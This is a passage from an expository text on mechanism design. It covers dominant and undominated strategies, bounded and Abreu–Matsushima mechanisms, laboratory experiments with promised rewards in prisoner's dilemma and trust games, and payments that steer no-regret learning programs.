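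Bidders can discover this without comparing every pair of bids. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, a paper from 2026, considers bids in whole units, where a bidder loses ties. Raising a bid from 7 to 8 then matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly 7, and it gains the bidder 3. Raising it from 12 to 13 matters only if the rival bid is 12, and it loses 2. Every step towards the true value helps or makes no difference, so a bidder who keeps comparing neighbouring bids ends up at the right one. (On this grid, bids of 10 and 11 always give the same payoff.)

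The dominance is only weak, since all three bids in the table give the same payoff against a rival bid of 5 or 14. The auction can therefore have equilibria in which the object goes to the bidder who values it less. Suppose the object is worth 10 to Ann and 6 to Bob, but Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20. Bob wins and pays nothing. Ann could win only by bidding more than 20 and paying 20, so neither gains by changing their bid.

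*Strictly strategy-proof auctions* (2018) shows that in a standard setting, a designer can make a weakly dominant strategy strictly dominant by an arbitrarily small change to the rules. For example, the seller could announce a 1% chance of ignoring the auction and instead picking a random bidder and a random price between 0 and 20. That bidder must buy at that price if their bid is at least as high. Every untruthful bid then carries some chance of missing a good purchase or making a bad one, whatever the others bid, so Bob's bid of 20 is no longer a best response.

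The designer also has to control what bidders know when they bid. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) points out that truthful bidding is no longer dominant if bidders announce their bids one after another. Suppose Ann values the item at 10 and bids first, and Bob plans to bid 0 if she bids 12 and 9 otherwise. If Ann bids her true value, she wins at a price of 9 and gains 1. If she bids 12, she wins at a price of 0 and gains 10.

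Payments can also make truthful reporting dominant when a group chooses something together. The usual method is to pay each player the value the others report, so that everyone's payoff rises and falls with the total. These payments need not sum to zero, so the designer may have to supply money. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) gives a family of mechanisms in which one extra piece of information helps with this problem.

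Suppose a project is worth 6 to Ann and 2 to Bob, and the designer knows only that the total is 8. The designer goes ahead with the project if the reported values add up to more than 4, and then pays each person the other's reported value minus 4, charging them if this is negative. Ann pays 2 and Bob receives 2, so both end up with 4. Each person gets the total minus 4 if the project goes ahead and nothing otherwise, so each wants it to go ahead exactly when the total exceeds 4. Neither can therefore gain by lying. If the total were 9, the designer would have to add 1, and if it were 7, there would be 1 left over.

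### Endless chains of dominated strategies

By the revelation principle, a designer who relies on dominant strategies can consider only direct mechanisms, in which players just report their types. This works because a dominant message is still dominant after the designer removes messages that the other players never send. An undominated message may become dominated after such a removal, because it may have been undominated only by doing well against a message that no one sends. A promiser can keep a strategy undominated in the same way, by offering payments that are never made.

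Designers who rely on undominated strategies therefore have to consider mechanisms with extra messages, and infinitely many messages turn out to give them far too much power. Sen presents an example from Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*. There are two outcomes, $a$ and $b$, and the rule always gives Row the one that Row likes less. In a direct mechanism, Row would simply lie. The following table shows part of a mechanism that nevertheless implements the rule:

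| | Column sends "usual" | Column sends 1 | Column sends 2 | Column sends 3 | Column sends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row sends "plain"** | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| **Row sends 1** | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| **Row sends 2** | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| **Row sends 3** | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $b$ |

There are infinitely many numbered messages. Suppose Row prefers $a$. Each numbered message dominates the one before it because it produces $a$ in one more case, so every numbered message is dominated. "Plain" is undominated because it does better than any given numbered message when Column sends a higher number. The rest of the mechanism makes "usual" Column's only undominated message and contains a similar chain for a Row player who prefers $b$. The predicted outcome is therefore $b$, even though Row could have had $a$ by sending any number.

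Jackson proved that if such mechanisms are allowed and preferences meet a basic condition, a designer can implement any social choice rule in undominated strategies. He took this as a sign that the mechanisms were flawed. He therefore required a mechanism to be *bounded*, which means that every dominated message is dominated by some undominated message, so a player who gives up a dominated message always has an undominated one to use instead.

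In Monderer and Tennenholtz's infinite game, Player 1 either names a number strictly between 0 and 1 or chooses a special strategy. The game is not bounded, because each number is dominated only by larger numbers, which are themselves dominated. The special strategy is the only undominated one, although it is not dominant, and the prediction that Player 1 will choose it depends entirely on there being no largest number to name. If Player 1 could also name 1, the game would be bounded, because 1 would dominate every smaller number.

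All finite mechanisms are bounded, and so are some infinite ones. For example, a second-price auction where bidders can bid any amount is bounded because bidding one's true value dominates every other bid.

### What bounded mechanisms can achieve

Requiring mechanisms to be bounded restores a limit on which rules the designer can implement. Suppose a bounded mechanism implements a rule, and $a$ is an acceptable outcome when Row has a certain type. Then some undominated message of Row's produces $a$, given suitable messages from the others. Now suppose Row has a different type, while the others' types and messages stay the same. If Row's message is still undominated, $a$ is still possible. If not, some undominated message dominates it and produces an outcome that the new type likes at least as much as $a$. The rule's acceptable outcomes for the new type must therefore include one that this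 type likes at least as much as $a$.

Jackson called this condition *strategy-resistance*. The rule that always gives Row the worse outcome violates it, since a Row player who prefers $a$ gets $b$ but would get $a$ by pretending to be the other type. For a social choice function, the condition means that no one can gain by pretending to be another type, which dominant strategies already require. Undominated strategies can therefore help only if the designer accepts more than one outcome for some combinations of types. Even then, strategy-resistance is not always enough.

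In *Undominated strategies and coordination in normalform games* (1991), Börgers showed that some procedures for collective decisions always lead to Pareto-efficient outcomes, even if players might use any undominated strategy. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. Sen describes one such procedure, in which three friends each name a favourite restaurant and a number from 1 to 3. The remainder when the sum of the numbers is divided by 3 determines whose favourite they go to. Naming a false favourite is dominated by naming the true one with the same number, because the restaurant a person names matters only when that person is selected. The friends therefore always end up at someone's first choice.

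That rules out compromises. If Ann ranks three restaurants $x$, $y$, $z$ and Bob ranks them $z$, $y$, $x$, they may well want to consider $y$. Compromise is difficult because a player needs a message that secures their favourite when possible, so that lying is dominated, and this message may also dominate the one that leads to a compromise. Börgers found a variant of approval voting that makes every efficient outcome possible with three alternatives, but it fails with four or more. He also proved that with two players or three alternatives, no bounded mechanism can both guarantee efficiency and require a compromise for some combination of preferences.

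For almost thirty years, it was not known whether a bounded mechanism could make all the efficient outcomes possible for any number of alternatives. *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* (Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues, 2019) proved that it could. In Sen's account of the mechanism, a player can play "blue", which gives them their favourite in some situations, or "green", which can lead to compromises. Green is strictly better than blue in some situations, so blue does not dominate it. The mechanism makes compromises possible but does not select them, so the players may still end up at someone's first choice.

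An earlier answer, *Implementation in undominated strategies with partially honest agents* (Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers, 2017), assumes that players are partially honest, meaning they lie only if it gets them a better outcome. Players report their preferences several times, and if two messages lead to the same outcome, they prefer the one with fewer lies. The construction starts with a simple mechanism and adds messages that dominate those leading to unwanted outcomes. The new messages may cause problems that require further messages, possibly without end, but partial honesty keeps the mechanism bounded. The paper describes exactly which rules a designer can implement under this assumption, and shows that a finite mechanism is enough for the rule that accepts every efficient outcome.

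Sen also reports work with Mukherjee and Muto that starts with a rule that already works in dominant strategies and adds outcomes the designer likes. The players must like the additions no better than the original outcome. For example, if the two highest values in an auction are 10 and 7, the winner pays 7 under the second-price rule. A seller would prefer the winner to pay 10. No mechanism can guarantee that in dominant strategies, but a finite mechanism can make exactly these two outcomes possible in undominated strategies.

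The same method applies to public goods. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and each of three people values it at either 0 or 6. The standard dominant-strategy mechanism charges people only if the decision to build depends on their report. If all three value the bridge at 6, any two of them are enough to justify it, so no one pays and someone else has to cover the cost. The designer can add an outcome in which each person pays a third of the cost.

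Sen says that the larger rule *outperforms* the original one because every added outcome is better for the designer. This is a weak sense of "outperforms", since the players might never choose messages that lead to the added outcomes.

### What the designer can guarantee

Yamashita (2014), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, judges mechanisms by a stricter standard. The designer has beliefs about how likely each combination of types is, but none about which undominated messages the players will send. For each combination of types, the designer finds the worst result that undominated messages could produce, then averages these results, weighting each by how likely the designer believes that combination is. The best mechanism has the highest average.

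Searching through all possible mechanisms would be hopeless, because the best one might contain any number of extra messages. Yamashita instead found an upper limit on what any of them can guarantee. Let $q_i$ be bidder $i$'s chance of winning, $p_i$ the payment and $v_i$ the value of the object to the bidder. When bidders know their own values, no finite mechanism that lets them opt out can guarantee the designer more than the best rule that satisfies

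$$v_i\, q_i(v_i, v_{-i}) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i}) \;\geq\; \int_0^{v_i} q_i(t, v_{-i})\, dt.$$

The left side is the bidder's gain, and the right side is the least the seller must leave the bidder. For example, if a bidder would win with any value above 6, a bidder with a value of 10 must gain at least 4. Otherwise that bidder would do better by behaving like someone with a slightly lower value.

Under certain conditions on the distribution of values, a version of the second-price auction reaches this limit. The mechanism that sometimes charges the winner their full value still has the second-price outcome as its worst case, so a seller who wants to maximise worst-case revenue gains nothing from using it.

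For trade between one buyer and one seller, a posted price gives the best guarantee of total gains, under certain conditions on the distribution. The designer names a price, and the two trade only if both accept. At a price of 5, a buyer who values the object at 8 will trade with a seller who values it at 3, but not with one who values it at 6, even though that trade would create a gain of 2.

Yamashita's other application is to auctions, such as one for an oilfield, in which each bidder may have information that would affect the others' estimates of the value. If a bidder knows only that the field is worth between 1 and 2, a bid below 1 or above 2 is dominated, but any bid in between may be reasonable. Suppose three bidders think the field is worth 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 4 to 6 to them. Their lowest undominated bids are 1, 3 and 4, so a second-price auction will bring in at least 3. No bidder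 has a dominant strategy, but Yamashita proved that a version of this auction still gives the best revenue guarantee under conditions similar to those for known values.

A related literature applies dominance to the designer's choice of mechanism. *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) defines an "undominated mechanism" as one for which no alternative does at least as well for the designer under every distribution of types and better under some. This property does not indicate whether the players' strategies are dominated.

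### Many small parts and a small fine

The designer can achieve much more if players can rely on one another to avoid dominated strategies. In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) divided a decision into many small parts, so that even a tiny fine would exceed what a player could gain from any one part.

In *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, Sefton and Yavaş (1996) explain the method with a game in which two players each choose red or blue. Each gets 480 if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue and nothing if their choices differ. Red is the obvious choice, but suppose the designer wants both players to choose blue.

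The designer asks each player for a sequence of 100 choices and pairs the two sequences in order. Each pair of choices is worth a hundredth of the original payoffs, so each player gets 4.8 if both choose red and 2.4 if both choose blue. The designer also fines a player 5 if their first red comes before the other player's. If their first reds come at the same point, both pay the fine.

Consider a sequence that starts with red, and change only its first choice to blue.

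- If the other player also starts with red, the change loses 4.8 but avoids the fine of 5, a net gain of 0.2.
- If the other player starts with blue, the change gains 2.4 and can't make the fine worse, because a player who starts with red against blue is certain to pay it.

Starting with red is therefore strictly dominated. Once both players rule it out, the same reasoning applies to the second choice, so choosing red there is strictly dominated too. After 100 rounds of elimination, each player's only remaining strategy is 100 blues in a row. No one pays a fine, and each player gets 240 instead of 480.

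With $T$ parts, the fine only has to exceed $480/T$, so the designer can make it as small as needed by adding parts. A promiser could also get both players to choose blue by offering each of them more than 480 for choosing blue when the other chooses red. The promiser would pay nothing, because both choosing blue is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The offer makes blue dominant immediately. The small fine avoids such a large promise, but it requires 100 rounds of reasoning about the other player, and so a strong assumption about what the players know of each other.

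In this example, the designer knows the payoffs. Abreu and Matsushima's theorem also covers a designer who does not know the players' types, if the players know one another's. With at least three players and under very weak conditions, the designer can implement any social choice function *virtually*, meaning that the desired outcome occurs with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. The mechanisms are finite, and the result still holds if players use mixed strategies.

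The remaining probability gives the players a reason to tell the truth about themselves. Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, give a version in which players speak in turn and hear everything said before. In each of $K$ stages, every player reports the types of all $n$ players. Each stage controls an equal share of the probability of the main outcome, which follows the report if at least $n-1$ players agree on it. In a final stage, players report only their own types. With a small total probability $\varepsilon$, the designer uses one of these final reports to choose from a menu on which the truth gives that player the best result. The last player to have contradicted the final reports pays a fine $\delta$, where

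$$\frac{\xi}{K} < \delta < \frac{\varepsilon \Delta}{n}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the most that any player could gain from changing the main outcome, and a player whose final report is used loses more than $\Delta$ by lying. With three players, $\varepsilon = 3\%$, $\Delta = 20$ and $\xi = 30$, the designer could use 400 stages and a fine of 0.1. A player who lies in the final report then loses more than 0.2 on average and saves at most 0.1, so the final reports are true. A player who lies in stage 400 could gain at most 0.075 and would be fined 0.1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the first.

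Abreu and Matsushima's players report simultaneously, and the first to deviate pays the fine. Fining the first to deviate would not work in Glazer and Perry's version, because once the players had heard someone lie, no one else would have to fear the fine. Both versions can do without money, because the designer can instead punish a player by reducing the chance of using that player's final report to choose from the menu.

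### The dispute over long chains of reasoning

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that people would follow the argument through so many rounds. They suspected that players in the game with red and blue "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", which is red.

The payoffs show why this is plausible. With 100 parts and a fine of 5, two players who choose red throughout get 475 each. Either could gain only 0.2 by starting with blue. A player who follows the argument to its end and chooses blue throughout gets nothing if the other chooses red throughout. Of these two sequences, red throughout is better for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 34% chance that the other player will choose it. The theory requires each player to be confident that the other has followed all 100 steps.

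In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima replied that repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies is a widely accepted form of reasoning. Critics had pointed to paradoxes that arise when everyone is supposed to know that everyone is rational. In a game with several moves, a player may see someone do what no rational player would do and then have to decide what to expect next. Abreu and Matsushima argued that this can't happen in their mechanism, because the players move simultaneously. (Glazer and Perry's sequential version gives up this defence.)

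The reply deals with the logical problem but not with the doubt about how people behave. Abreu and Matsushima said their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would do reasonably well, and Sefton and Yavaş later tested this in the laboratory.

Another approach uses fewer rounds of elimination. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, found conditions under which two rounds are enough. The number of messages also stays the same however close the designer wants to get to the desired outcome.

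A mechanism can also avoid the small chance of a different outcome, but it then relies on weak dominance. *Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) showed that with three or more players who know one another's types, mechanisms with arbitrarily small fines can implement any social choice function exactly if players repeatedly eliminate weakly dominated strategies. These mechanisms give the same result whatever the order of elimination.

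Repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies can lead to a poor outcome in a mechanism that was not designed for it. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) examines the AGV mechanism, which pays players according to the expected effect of their reports on others. In an example with three players, two of them are each equally likely to have a low or a high type. Repeated elimination, in any order, leaves only the strategies in which both always report a high type. If both types are in fact low, the mechanism selects an outcome with a total payoff of −5, although outcomes with a total of 0 are available.

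The assumption that players know one another's types can be just as fragile. Moore and Repullo's well-known family of multi-stage mechanisms implements almost any rule if the players have complete information. But for many rules, arbitrarily small doubts about what others know are enough to create additional equilibria with bad outcomes. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes this as the main negative finding about multi-stage mechanisms. It lists implementation by finite, direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the main unsolved problems.

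### Why small fines need something like money

When players don't know one another's types, a designer can implement a social choice function in iteratively undominated strategies only if it meets two conditions. The first is incentive compatibility, which means that no player expects to gain by lying if the others tell the truth. The second, which is usually easy to satisfy, concerns whether the mechanism can tell the types apart. Abreu and Matsushima's proof that a designer can implement functions meeting these conditions also assumes that, for each player, there are two lotteries that this player ranks one way and everyone else either ranks the opposite way or considers equally good. This assumption is easy to satisfy with money, because the designer can fine one player without hurting anyone else.

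The assumption looked like a technical convenience until Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), in *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, showed that no one could simply drop it. In their example, each of three players independently has type A with a probability of 1% and type B with a probability of 99%. There are three outcomes. Everyone gets 1 from outcome $a$ if most players have type A, and 1 from outcome $b$ if most have type B. Otherwise these outcomes pay nothing, and outcome $c$ never pays anything. The designer wants to implement this function:

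| Players' types | Chance of $a$ | Chance of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | 0% | 100% |
| Two A and one B | 90% | 10% |
| One A and two B | 10% | 90% |
| Three B | 10% | 90% |

If everyone tells the truth, each player expects about 0.90, whatever their type. A player who lies alone expects about 0.88, so the function is incentive compatible. But if all three players always claim to have type A, the outcome is always $b$. A player with type B then expects 0.9999 and one with type A expects 0.9801, so both types do better than when everyone tells the truth.

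No finite mechanism can eliminate this kind of cooperation. The players have identical interests, so when the others follow the plan that is best for everyone, no player can do better than to follow it too. The strategies in that plan are therefore not strictly dominated in any round of elimination. In any mechanism that produced the designer's function, the players could also imitate three type A players, so their best plan is at least as good for them as this joint lie, and better than the outcome the designer wanted. Kunimoto and Serrano proved that virtual implementation fails for the same reason.

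In the red and blue game, the players also had identical interests at first, since both preferred to choose red throughout. The fine changed that by giving each a reason to let the other choose red first.

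## How people and learning programs respond

Laboratory experiments can show whether people avoid dominated strategies when real money is at stake, and whether it matters if the dominance is strict or weak.

### Promised rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Andreoni and Varian (1999) ran the first laboratory test of the compensation mechanism, in which each player promises the other a reward for cooperating before they play a prisoner's dilemma. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, give the payoffs:

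| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Player 1 gains 3 by defecting and Player 2 gains 4, whatever the other player does. If Player 1 is promised exactly 3 for cooperating and Player 2 exactly 4, both are indifferent, and one more unit each makes cooperation strictly dominant. Cooperation rose from 26% without promises to 50.5% with them. The 50.5% is an average over all the promises players made, including those too small to make cooperation dominant, so it doesn't measure how often people rejected a dominant strategy.

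Charness and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2007, chose three games in which moderate rewards make mutual cooperation an equilibrium without making cooperation dominant. They ran nine sessions with 16 students each. For each game, two sessions allowed promises and one did not. The students played 25 rounds, with partners drawn at random from their own group of four. Payoffs are in cents, with Player 1's first:

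| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| **Only Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 60 | 4, 60 | 8, 44 |
| **Only Player 2 cooperates** | 52, 8 | 40, 8 | 52, 0 |
| **Both defect** | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| **Cooperation without promises** | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| **Cooperation with promises** | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

Promises roughly quadrupled cooperation in every game. The experimenters recruited students with high grades or degrees in mathematics or science, who may have been better than most people at working out their incentives.

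These results suggest that a promise can work well without making cooperation dominant. They leave open whether dominance helps further, because Andreoni and Varian studied different people playing a different game, and their subjects cooperated more to begin with.

When cooperation is only an equilibrium choice, players have to rely on each other. Suppose a player gains $a$ by defecting against a cooperator and $b$ by defecting against a defector, and the other player has promised a reward $H$ between the two. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if the probability that the other player cooperates is at least

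$$\frac{b - H}{b - a}.$$

With a reward of 12 in Game 2, this threshold is 50% for both players. With the same reward in Game 3, it is 75% for Player 1 and 80% for Player 2, which may help explain why promises worked less well there. Charness and colleagues also point out that mutual cooperation adds only 20 cents to the players' total in Game 3, compared with 40 in the other two games.

When promises made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, each extra cent offered to a player raised their chance of cooperating by three to four percentage points. The amount the player had promised to pay had no significant effect. This fits the theory, because a player owes the reward whenever the other player cooperates, whatever they do themselves.

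The theory does not explain why equal promises worked best. In Game 2, both players promised 9 on 27 occasions and both cooperated on 23 of them, although each needed to be at least seven-eighths sure that the other would cooperate. Equal rewards cancel out when both players cooperate, so each ends up with the original payoff. Charness and colleagues suggest that matching promises may make players think the other is more likely to cooperate.

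Other tests of the mechanism have had mixed results. Midler, Figuières and Willinger (2013) investigated why in *Choice overload, coordination and inequality* and found that the mechanism became less effective when players had more strategies. Unequal outcomes also affected how well it worked, but additional equilibria did not make it less effective.

### Ties and strict advantages

In some of Charness and colleagues' rounds, a player was promised a payment for cooperating that exactly equaled the gain from betraying a cooperator. That player earned the same from either choice when the other player cooperated. If both players' promises were otherwise large enough, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, but defection weakly dominated cooperation for that player.

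Mutual cooperation was much less common after promises with a tie. For the promises in Game 1 that could lead to cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the published percentages imply that both players cooperated after 88 of the 128 pairs without a tie, but after only 3 of the 41 pairs with one. In Game 3, the rates were about a third without a tie and a sixth with one. Across all three games, a tie lowered the chance of mutual cooperation by 32 percentage points after adjustment for the size of the promises and their effect on inequality. In Game 3 alone, the adjusted difference was close to zero.

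People who avoid weakly dominated strategies would behave this way, but so would people who resent a mean offer. Charness and colleagues compare a promise that creates a tie to an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or reject the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a recipient who is offered nothing can punish the proposer at no cost.

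Bracht (2010), in *Contracting in the trust game*, tested a simpler game in which only one person makes a promise. An investor can keep 2, or invest it with an allocator who then has 8. The allocator either splits the 8 equally or keeps it all. Before the investor decides, the allocator can make a binding offer to pay the investor for investing.

Bracht divided 240 people into four groups of 60, who first played five rounds without offers. In the next ten rounds, one group still had no offers, and the others could offer up to 1, 2 or 3. These are the results for the group with the highest limit:

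| Offer | Investor gets by investing, if the allocator splits or keeps | Investor gets by not investing | Is investing dominant? | Share who invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 or 0 | 2 | No | 30% |
| 1 | 5 or 1 | 2 | No | 34% |
| 2 | 6 or 2 | 2 | Weakly | 67% |
| 3 | 7 or 3 | 2 | Strictly | 93% |

An investor who is certain that the allocator will keep everything expects to get 2 whether they accept or refuse an offer of 2. Accepting leaves the allocator with 6, while refusing leaves them with nothing. If the offer is 3, the investor gets at least 1 less by refusing than by accepting.

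Investors may also have seen the largest possible offer as a sign of goodwill. After an offer of 1, 56% of them invested if the allocator could not have offered more, compared with 34% to 36% if the allocator could have. This might partly explain why offering 3 worked so well. But when 2 was the largest possible offer, only 70% invested after receiving it, well below the 93% who invested after an offer of 3.

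The gap also widened with experience. In the group that could offer at most 2, investment after an offer of 2 fell from 77% in the first five rounds with offers to 65% in the last five. In the group that could offer 3, investment after offers of 2 or 3 rose from 79% to 90%.

Allocators who intended to keep the proceeds did better when they offered enough to create strict dominance. At the observed rates, an offer of 3 earned them about 4.65 on average, and an offer of 2 earned 4.03. In theory, the extra payment could be as small as a penny, but Bracht allowed only whole units, and one unit was half of what the investor started with. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a substantial strict advantage, but not whether they would respond to a much smaller one.

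The allocators' choices suggest that a player's payoff can include more than money. Once an investor had invested, keeping everything gave the allocator 4 more than splitting, whether or not the allocator had paid for the investment. Yet in the group without offers, allocators split 41% of the time. After paying 3 for the investment, fewer than 4% did so. Splitting after that payment would have left the investor with 7 and the allocator with 1. Someone who dislikes unequal results could therefore split when there was no offer but keep everything after paying.

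### Weak dominance with other motives on its side

People sometimes follow weak dominance reliably. In *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma*, Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa (2017) describe a procedure that lets each player approve or reject the other's choice after a prisoner's dilemma. If either rejects, both receive the payoffs from mutual defection.

In the running example, those payoffs are 3 each. After mutual cooperation, approving gives a player 7 if the other approves too and 3 otherwise, while rejecting always gives 3. Approving is therefore weakly dominant. A lone cooperator gets 0 if both approve and 3 if anyone rejects, so rejecting is weakly dominant for that player. If the players follow these strategies, the first stage becomes:

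| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 3, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Cooperation now weakly dominates defection for both players. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this table, however, so subgame-perfect equilibrium does not clearly predict cooperation.

In a laboratory test of the approval mechanism, people cooperated 90% of the time in the first round and 93.2% on average over 19 rounds. Saijo and colleagues also found more cooperation under this procedure than under the compensation mechanism. But a player who eliminates weakly dominated strategies will approve a fair result and refuse a betrayal, which many people might do anyway. Some people's choices reflected reciprocity or a dislike of inequality. The high rate is therefore stronger evidence that the procedure works than that people look for weakly dominated strategies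 and eliminate them.

### When dominance is hard to see

In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is weakly dominant, and fairness gives no obvious reason to bid that way. Laboratory bidders still often bid more than their values. Kagel, Harstad and Levin found this in 1987. They also found that bidders came much closer to the dominant strategy in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains.

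Overbidding can cost bidders little, because they lose money only when the highest rival bid falls between their value and their bid. They may therefore learn little from experience. Truthful bidding is only weakly dominant here, so this evidence does not show that people would also ignore a strict advantage they could see.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) offers an explanation for the difference between the auctions. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, starting from the first point where the two call for different actions. A player can recognise such a strategy without comparing results case by case.

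Suppose the price in an ascending auction has reached 8, and a bidder with a value of 10 is deciding whether to leave. Leaving gives 0. Staying until the price reaches 10 gives at least 0, so staying is obviously better. In a sealed-bid auction, bidding 10 might give nothing, while bidding 13 might give as much as 10 if no one else bids above 0. The bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid to see that bidding 10 is still dominant. In Li's experiments, people played the dominant strategy significantly more often when it was obvious.

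The same test applies to payment promises. In the running prisoner's dilemma, a promise of 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and 3.10 for cooperating with a defector makes cooperation weakly dominant. Cooperating then pays 9 against a cooperator and 3.10 against a defector, while defecting pays 9 and 3. Cooperation is not obviously dominant, because its lowest payoff, 3.10, is less than the highest payoff from defecting, 9. If the promiser raises the second offer from 3.10 to 9, cooperation becomes obviously dominant, because it always pays 9 and defecting never pays more. The promiser still pays 4 in total if both players cooperate.

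The promiser sometimes has to pay to make a dominant strategy obvious. In the game with two service providers, the promise costs nothing and makes Agent 1's dominant strategy obvious, because Agent 1 then gets at least 6 from the fast provider and at most 4 from the slow one. The slow provider is not obviously dominant for Agent 2, who gets 4 from it if Agent 1 uses the fast one but could get 6 from the fast provider if Agent 1 used the slow one. To make the slow provider obviously dominant, the promiser would have to pay Agent 2 an additional 2 at the profile the agents actually reach.

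Bracht's investors responded much better to an offer of 3 than to an offer of 2, but obviousness cannot explain the difference. Investing was obviously dominant after either offer, because it guaranteed at least 2 and not investing never paid more than 2. However, not investing was costly only after the offer of 3.

Mechanisms that use many rounds of elimination have a different problem, because players must also trust one another's reasoning. In the game where each of two players would naturally choose red, a small fine for being the first to choose red is supposed to lead both to choose blue throughout. Sefton and Yavaş found that such mechanisms produced some of the choices the designer wanted, but more choices reflected the focal outcome. Strengthening the mechanism made it less successful when the designer's outcome was both worse for the players and riskier, as blue is.

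Each step of that argument uses strict dominance. The failure supports Glazer and Rosenthal's doubts about whether people will follow the whole chain of steps, but it does not show that people choose strategies they can see are strictly dominated.

### Payments to learning programs

Programs that play a game repeatedly can also make contracts with one another. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* considers agreements that only transfer rewards, because agreements that prescribe actions can be harder to specify or enforce. Each program still chooses its own actions, so the effect of the payments depends on how it learns.

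Many learning methods have a guarantee about *regret*, the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by using the single best strategy in every round, given what the others did. A program is *no-regret* if its average regret per round falls to zero over time.

Strict dominance limits how often a low-regret learning program can depart from the desired strategy. If a promise makes that strategy pay at least $g$ more than any other, whatever the other players do, each round in which the program uses another strategy adds at least $g$ to its regret. A program with a total regret of at most $R$ can therefore use other strategies in at most $R/g$ rounds.

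In the joining game, where two players gain 2 each by joining together and a lone joiner loses 1, a promise of 1.1 for joining alone makes joining better than staying out by at least 0.1. Suppose two programs play a million rounds, each with a total regret of at most 1,000. Each can stay out in at most 10,000 rounds, so the promiser pays at most 22,000 in total, or an average of 0.022 per round.

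A larger promise can cost the promiser less. Promising 3 for joining alone raises the smallest advantage of joining to 2. With the same limit on regret, each program can then stay out in at most 500 rounds, so the promiser pays at most 3,000.

Weak dominance gives no such protection. The police promise described earlier makes confessing weakly dominant for two bank robbers and is supposed to cost nothing. If one program always confesses, the other gets the same payoff from all three strategies, so it can stay silent forever without regret. Confessing is still the first program's best response, and the police would then owe it the full reward in every round.

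The promiser can break such ties by adding a small payment $g$ for each player at the desired profile. A larger $g$ costs more in every round, while a smaller one lets the programs stray more often. If the limit on total regret is the square root of the number of rounds $T$, a suitable compromise is

$$g = T^{-1/4}.$$

Over 100 million rounds, $g$ is 0.01. Someone who promises payments to two players then pays at most 0.02 per round to break the ties, and each program departs from the intended action in at most 1% of rounds. Both bounds approach zero as the number of rounds grows, even though the total payment keeps rising.

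A fixed total budget is not always enough. In the joining game, suppose the promiser can spend at most 100 in total. Both programs could stay out unless the promiser offers one of them at least 1 for joining alone, in which case only that program joins. This can happen at most 100 times before the money runs out, so the programs' total regret from those rounds has a fixed limit. They have no regret in the other rounds, because joining alone would have lost them money. Their average regret therefore falls to zero even though they almost never join together.

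Zhang and colleagues proved these limits for a wider class of games in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023). A promiser with a fixed total budget cannot always steer no-regret learners to the desired equilibrium, but a total budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds can be enough.

The payment limit needed to steer learning programs also depends on what the promiser can observe. If the promiser sees each program's complete strategy, a constant limit on the payment in any one round is enough to steer them. In games with several moves, the promiser may see only the moves the programs actually make, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang and colleagues proved that a constant limit per round is then not always enough. Steering is still possible if the limit can rise with the number of rounds, even while the average payment falls to zero.
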